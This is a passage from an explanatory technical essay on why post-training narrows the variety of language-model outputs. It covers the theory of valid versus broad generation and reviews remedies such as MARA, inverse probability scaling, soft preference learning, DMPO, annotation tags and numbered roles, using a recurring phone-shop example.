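Some of Think's narrowness may have come from its teachers' training, since DeepSeek-R1 had also gone through reinforcement learning. If so, the shortage of sources explains how Olmo became narrow but not why its teachers were narrow.

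### Comparing the explanations

Several of these explanations describe different steps in one process. Disagreement among raters and a preference for familiar text create differences in reward, and a small $\beta$ turns those differences into a concentrated target distribution. Reverse KL and the rich-get-richer effect can then narrow the model further as it trains toward that target. The explanations still predict different results in some cases, such as when two replies are equally good or when training has no KL penalty.

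| Explanation | A and C are equally good | Training has no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL seeks modes | Training may find only one | The explanation doesn't apply directly |
| The target is concentrated | With equal rewards, they stay at 10 to 3 | Only the highest-scoring replies remain |
| Majorities are amplified | A slight majority of raters decides | Only the majority's choice remains |
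| Raters prefer familiar text | A wins because it is more typical | Only the most familiar good reply remains |
| Expected reward feeds on itself | A wins because it starts ahead | Collapse is easiest |
| Demonstrations are too narrow | Their ratio in the data decides | No difference |

Olmo 3's training is the clearest evidence that reverse KL alone doesn't explain the collapse. The Think model lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes forward KL, so mode seeking under reverse KL can't have caused that loss.

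Olmo 3's reinforcement learning doesn't fit the usual account either, because it had no KL penalty. The RLHF Book's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* explains that reinforcement learning is equivalent to minimizing a reverse KL only when the objective includes that penalty. This leaves preference training as the stage where reverse KL could have had its usual role. Preference training narrowed Instruct much more than Think, which had little variety left.

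The same results seem to conflict with the claim that maximizing expected reward makes collapse inevitable. The RL-Zero versions had no other post-training and no penalty to oppose this effect, so it should have been at its strongest, but they kept nearly all of their variety. Their training may have stopped before a collapse could develop. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of their variety, while those rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88%.

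Typicality bias can't explain every loss of variety, because some rewards don't involve raters. On grade-school math problems, the reinforcement learning stage for Instruct removed 37% of the base model's variety, even though an automatic check gives no extra credit for a familiar style. Part of that loss came from removing wrong answers. The rest is consistent with a preference for whichever correct method was already most common, which either the target or the rich-get-richer effect could produce.

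Narrow demonstrations don't fully explain the collapse either, since Instruct had broader fine-tuning data than Think but its answers ended up about equally narrow. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affected when and how sharply variety fell, but not its final level. That conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two lineages, which weren't independent.

Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different companies' models were almost as similar as repeated answers from one model. If chance decided which answer won, separately trained models should often settle on different ones. The similarity therefore suggests causes that the models share, such as similar pre-training text, raters or judges with similar tastes, and fine-tuning data written by the same few models. The rich-get-richer effect could still contribute, since models trained on similar text would start out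 favoring the same answers.

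## Can a model keep good variety and drop bad behavior?

A good phone shop assistant would keep the adequate reply A and the excellent reply C, and drop the false reply B and the abusive reply D. Whether a learner can do this from examples alone depends on what the examples show and how much of the acceptable range the learner has to cover.

### Generating only valid answers

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes the problem as a game. It starts with a list of candidate languages, where a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, $K$, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually including all of them. After each string, the learner produces a string it hasn't seen, without being told whether it is valid. The learner succeeds if, after some finite point, everything it produces belongs to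 $K$.

They prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list, meaning a list whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that a learner usually can't work out from such examples which candidate is $K$.

Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer $i$, the set of integers from $i$ upward. A learner that has seen 5 and 9 can safely produce 10, because every candidate that contains 5 and 9 also contains 10. It can continue upward forever without knowing where $K$ begins, but it never produces 4, even if $K$ contains it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm has the same weakness, because it stays valid by generating from sparser and sparser parts of $K$. They left open whether any algorithm could avoid this.

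### Why valid examples alone aren't enough

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) answered the question for full coverage. Its learner produces a set of possible outputs. The learner is valid if every output belongs to $K$, and it has breadth if the outputs include every string in $K$ that it hasn't yet seen. The paper links lost breadth to an infinite forward KL and lost validity to an infinite reverse KL. The imitator that never gave reply D lacked breadth, and the one that recommended a microwave lacked validity.

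An example with the integers shows why a learner can't have both. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner's possible outputs are exactly the remaining numbers from 0 upward. This must happen eventually, because $K$ might start at 0. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upward until the learner settles on the numbers from −1 upward, then reveals −2, and so on. Over time this reveals every integer, so $K$ is the set of all integers, but the learner keeps returning to sets that omit every integer below some limit.

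In general, a learner can achieve both validity and full breadth only on lists for which it could identify $K$, which excludes most interesting lists. The first proof covered generators whose possible outputs a program can check, including any that write one token at a time. The result also holds when the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), removed the restriction on generators and showed that letting the learner miss finitely many strings helps only a little. Even with that allowance, no learner succeeds on the regular languages, which are far simpler than human languages.

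These theorems consider only which strings a model can produce and ignore how often it produces them. An ordinary language model gives every string some probability, so by these definitions it has full breadth and no validity, however rare its invalid outputs are. Every training example also counts as valid. If the training data is the phone shop's file, the rice myth and the insult both belong to $K$, and only invented replies like the microwave one are errors.

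The learner can eventually generate all of $K$ and nothing else if it also sees examples of what is not allowed, so that it eventually finds out for every string whether that string belongs to $K$. It can guess the earliest candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of $K$ disagrees with $K$ about some string, and the learner drops that candidate once it sees the string's label. Only finitely many candidates come before $K$, so the learner eventually settles on $K$. In the integer example, two labels are enough if they say that −100 is allowed and −101 is not.

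Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training can supply such negative examples, which would reduce invented answers while limiting mode collapse. But real feedback often only compares replies. A rater who prefers C to A may still find A acceptable, yet preference training makes A less likely anyway. Labels that mark each reply as acceptable or not would be closer to what the theorem requires.

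### How much a valid generator can cover

*Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard weaker than full coverage that Kleinberg and Wei proposed. It ranks the strings of $K$ by importance and measures the fraction of the top $n$ that the learner produces before the adversary reveals them, as $n$ grows. An English generator that only writes "this generator is good", "this generator is very good" and so on would be valid but score zero.

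Kleinberg and Wei proved that a valid learner can always reach one half. No deterministic learner can guarantee more, even if it knows $K$ from the start, because the adversary can always reveal the most important string that neither side has produced yet. The limit of one half therefore comes from taking turns with the adversary, and requiring the learner to stay valid does not lower it. Cai and colleagues give a simpler proof and show that a learner that makes random choices can reach $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, if the adversary fixes its order in advance.

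The conflict between validity and breadth returns under stricter standards. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) finds it for a local measure of breadth, under which good average coverage is not enough. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds it when the learner must produce strings by a deadline, but allowing a small rate of invalid outputs makes breadth possible again. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some lists of languages, allowing a higher rate of invalid outputs doesn't increase breadth.

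So theory doesn't rule out a model with substantial variety and few bad answers. But it suggests the model needs information about which answers are bad. The practical remedies differ in where they get that information.

### Changing the target of reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a target distribution in which small differences in reward become large differences in probability, and any existing imbalance between equally rewarded answers remains. Three remedies change that target.

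Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), the remedy proposed in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, adjusts the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely. It picks as an anchor $a$ a good answer that the reference model often gives. Every other answer $i$ that passes a quality threshold then receives the reward

$$\tilde R_i = R_a + \beta \log\frac{p_a}{p_i}.$$

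The second term cancels the reference model's preference for the anchor. With the phone shop's rewards (A 1.0, B 0, C 1.2, D −2) and a $\beta$ of 0.1, A is the anchor and C's reward becomes 1.12. The target is then an equal split between A and C. The split remains equal if $\beta$ falls to 0.02, whereas under the ordinary target nearly every customer would get C at that value.

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each answer's reward by how often the model currently gives that answer. Common answers then get no extra reinforcement for being common, and training converges to a model that gives each answer with probability proportional to its reward.

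Soft preference learning, from Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty into its two parts and gives each its own weight. The model maximizes

$$\sum_i q_i R_i + \alpha H(q) - \beta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{1}{p_i},$$

and its target is proportional to $p_i^{\beta/\alpha} e^{R_i/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the ordinary target. A larger $\alpha$ rewards variety without tying the model more closely to the reference model, and has the same effect as raising the temperature of whole replies by a factor of $\alpha/\beta$. At $\alpha = 1$, an answer that 60% of raters prefer to its only rival gets 60% of the probability if the reference model gives both equally often.

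The table shows what each method would aim for in the phone shop with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Inverse probability scaling needs non-negative rewards, so its row adds 2 to every reward and uses no KL penalty.

| Target | A, adequate | B, false | C, excellent | D, abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31.1% | under 0.001% | 68.9% | under 0.001% |
| MARA | 50.0% | 0.001% | 50.0% | under 0.001% |
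| Inverse probability scaling | 36.6% | 24.4% | 39.0% | 0 |
| Soft preference learning, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 40.1% | 0.2% | 59.7% | under 0.001% |
| Soft preference learning, $\alpha = 1$ | 40.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% | 1.6% |

All three methods make A more common, but two of them can also bring back the rice myth. Inverse probability scaling drops an answer only if its reward is zero, so it works better with a check that scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 than with a rating scale. With such a check, it would split the probability evenly between A and C. Soft preference learning gradually brings back bad replies as $\alpha$ rises.

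MARA is safe here because the judge clearly separates good replies from bad ones. If the judge mistakenly passed the one-in-a-million reply about prying out the battery with a knife, MARA's target would give it a third of the probability, the same as A and C. Ordinary reinforcement learning would keep that reply almost absent if it earned the same reward as A. MARA therefore depends heavily on its threshold, although in practice the model would seldom produce the knife reply in training and might never learn to give it.

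### Tests of the three targets

Sinha and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that a remedy can increase the number of distinct good answers. They trained language models on HypoSpace, whose puzzles each have several correct answers, and measured what share of all the correct answers the trained model found. GRPO is the ordinary algorithm, and FlowRL is an earlier method meant to preserve variety.

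| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures from a top view | Logic rules for DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The method also produced more distinct, high-quality molecules than a standard method in two design tasks. In the first, with 10,000 evaluations, it found 7,371 distinct molecules above a quality threshold, compared with 5,695 for the standard method. At a stricter threshold, it found 1,580, compared with 418. In the second task, with 5,000 evaluations, it found 1,478, compared with about 1.

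In all of these tasks, a program can check each answer and recognize when two answers are the same. Inverse probability scaling needs to recognize matching answers because it estimates an answer's probability from how often it appears in a small group of samples. On the causal puzzles, groups of 4 samples recovered only 17.6% of the answers, barely more than GRPO, while groups of 16 gave the best result. With stories, every sample in a group would usually be unique, so all would have the same estimated probability and the scaling would do nothing unless something first sorted the stories into kinds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are noisy when there are many possible outcomes. They also warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable answers if the reward doesn't penalize them enough, but they did not test how often this happens.

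Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant on human preferences and had it write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. With ordinary preference training, the doctor often had the same name, gender and relationship to the patient. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made these details more varied but filled some stories with strings that weren't words. Soft preference learning with $\alpha/\beta = 2$ gave a similar increase in variety with much less damage to the text. The paper reports that this method also produced more correct answers to hard math problems when the model got several attempts. Quality began to fall at high values of $\alpha$, and the best results came from settings well short of $\alpha = 1$.

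GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Some of the language tasks had no automatically checkable answers, which makes it harder to tell whether an unusual answer is also a good one.

### Changing the divergence

Other remedies keep the reward but replace reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* uses forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty can use answers sampled from the initial model, so training regularly revisits what that model could do. The paper compares this to rehearsal. It reports better results on math and database queries, both on the first attempt and over several attempts, and less forgetting of other skills.

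Rehearsal preserves the initial model's bad behavior as well as its good behavior. In the phone shop, a forward KL penalty brought back some of the myths and insults that the reverse penalty nearly eliminated. This matters less for math, where a wrong attempt among several correct ones does little harm.

In distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), the method in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, the model writes a group of answers to a problem. Each answer gets a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\alpha$ is a temperature. Training penalizes the squared difference between these shares and the relative weights the model gives the answers, which are based on its average log probability per token. *Beyond Mode Collapse* calls this an approximation of forward KL, although it uses squared error instead of the divergence itself to keep training stable.

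The target covers only answers that the model has just written, so DMPO can stop a model from abandoning a solution it still sometimes finds but can't recover one it no longer produces. Every answer in the group, including the wrong ones, also keeps a positive target share. With an $\alpha$ of 1 and rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a group of two right and two wrong answers would have targets of 36.6% for each right answer and 13.4% for each wrong one. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the wrong answers' share.

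DMPO's tests used optimization puzzles such as finding a short route through many cities. The main score, the quality ratio, measures how close the solutions are to the best known ones. It rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% on text puzzles and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. Math performance improved by 2.0%. These results suggest the model explored better, but the scores don't count distinct solutions. A model could raise them by finding one better solution and repeating it.

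### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model when the fine-tuning data are narrow, so some remedies change what the model learns from the data. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate what a reply is about from how well it is written. During pretraining, short tags before each passage describe its topic, setting, characters and so on. During fine-tuning, the model sees a prompt, tags and a reply, but the loss ignores the tags, so the model learns how to write a good reply about a given subject without learning which subjects the fine-tuning data favor. When someone uses the model, it first writes its own tags and then a reply that fits them. If $z$ stands for the tags, the intended distribution is

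$$q(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z p_{\text{pre}}(z \mid \text{prompt})\; p_{\text{post}}(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}, z).$$

Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters from scratch. Another model labeled eight features of the stories these models generated, such as location and genre, and the table gives the average entropy of those labels.

| Model | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
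|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Training with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Training with tags, but none written before the reply | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

For the largest model, the tags prevented about 85% of the loss. The method also produced more varied stories at the same judged quality across a range of temperatures. Average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests was nearly identical, at 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without. But the model with tags did worse on seven of the nine tests, by up to 3 points, and an 8-point gain on one test made up the difference. The models are tiny by current standards, and some of their stories are barely coherent.

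The tags have to describe things that ought to vary. If the phone shop's tags named the kind of advice, the model would keep writing "rice" in 30% of its tags, and fine-tuning would make the rice advice more polite but no less frequent. Springer and colleagues recommend tags for choices that the prompt leaves open. Their tests didn't measure whether the method also preserves harmful subjects from web text.

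A simpler approach is to make the fine-tuning data varied. In a controlled experiment by the same team, standard fine-tuning on stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics produced more varied models as the number of topics rose. Spectrum Tuning, a method from 2025, applies this principle by fine-tuning on many tasks that call for a range of answers. How well it works should depend on whether those tasks contain only good answers, because the model learns to copy the whole range.

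### Giving the model numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains one model to behave differently under different instructions. The method, called MoDA, puts "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on before the same request, up to six roles. Each reply earns a reward for quality and another for how much its meaning differs from the most similar reply given under another role. A reply gets the second reward only if a reward model scores it above a threshold based on the original model's replies to that request. Without a role, the model answers as usual, which suits questions with one correct answer, such as the date of Einstein's birthday.

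When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. The table covers harder requests. "Distance" is the average difference in meaning between replies, and each benchmark has its own quality score.

| Benchmark | Reasoning first? | Distance, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (open-ended requests) | no | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
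| NoveltyBench | yes | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | no | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| HypoBench | yes | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience (research ideas) | no | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| PreScience | yes | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

Variety rose in every row, but quality fell in five of the six. The paper's claim that MoDA improves both at once is based on the variety of replies written under the roles and the accuracy of single answers written without them. That accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2% without reasoning and from 75.8% to 76.8% with it. The gain shows that the training didn't damage ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the varied replies were good.

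One of the paper's examples shows how variety can make answers less relevant. When prompted for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, including *The Great Gatsby* but also a recent crime novel that few such lists would include.

The quality threshold was still needed. A version rewarded only for diversity had the most varied replies but the lowest accuracy, and its accuracy collapsed when roles were added. Adding the quality and diversity rewards together without a threshold worked only for some weights. The developers also had to penalize replies in the wrong language, because the model had learned to switch languages, which made its replies look different.

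### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy changes only the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling in the paper that described raters' preference for familiar text. The user asks the model for several replies and a probability for each, and the user or a program can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. A model that has collapsed onto one joke gives that joke whenever someone asks for a joke, but it typically gives five different jokes when asked for five.

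The SimBench survey results suggested that a model may contain more information about the range of answers than its own replies show. Springer and colleagues tested a related prompt that asked for several different stories in one conversation. It made the stories of assistants with up to 72 billion parameters more varied, but still much less varied than those of the base models.

Prompting for variety can also backfire. The MoDA paper tested String Seed of Thought, which has the model write a random string and use it to choose an answer. On NoveltyBench, variety fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.24, and quality fell from 4.90 to 0.46. On HypoBench, variety rose from 0.16 to 0.22 with a small loss of quality.

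A prompt gives the model no new information about which replies are bad. An assistant that accurately listed what the phone shop's staff say would include the rice myth at 30%. Asking only for less common replies would bring up both the excellent reply and the insult, so the user would still need a way to tell them apart.

### Where good variety was measured

The remedies are hard to compare because their tests measured different things.

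| Remedy | Did variety rise? | Did quality hold? | Could a program check the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability scaling | Yes, counting only good answers | Yes | Yes |
| MARA | Yes | Yes, according to the paper | For some tasks |
| Soft preference learning | Yes | At moderate settings | For math, not stories |
| Forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty | More problems solved in several attempts | Yes | Yes |
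| DMPO | Not counted directly | Solutions improved | Yes |
| Training with tags | Yes | Nearly | Not for stories |
| Numbered roles | Yes | Often fell in the varied replies | Not for the varied replies |

Inverse probability scaling has the clearest result because its tests counted distinct correct answers, so a strange wrong answer couldn't raise the score. For stories and advice, the evidence depends on quality scores from a model, which may favor familiar text over good but unusual replies. An average score can also hide a rare bad reply. If the phone shop's assistant went from always giving A to giving A and C equally often, with an insult once in a thousand replies, its variety and average quality would both rise.
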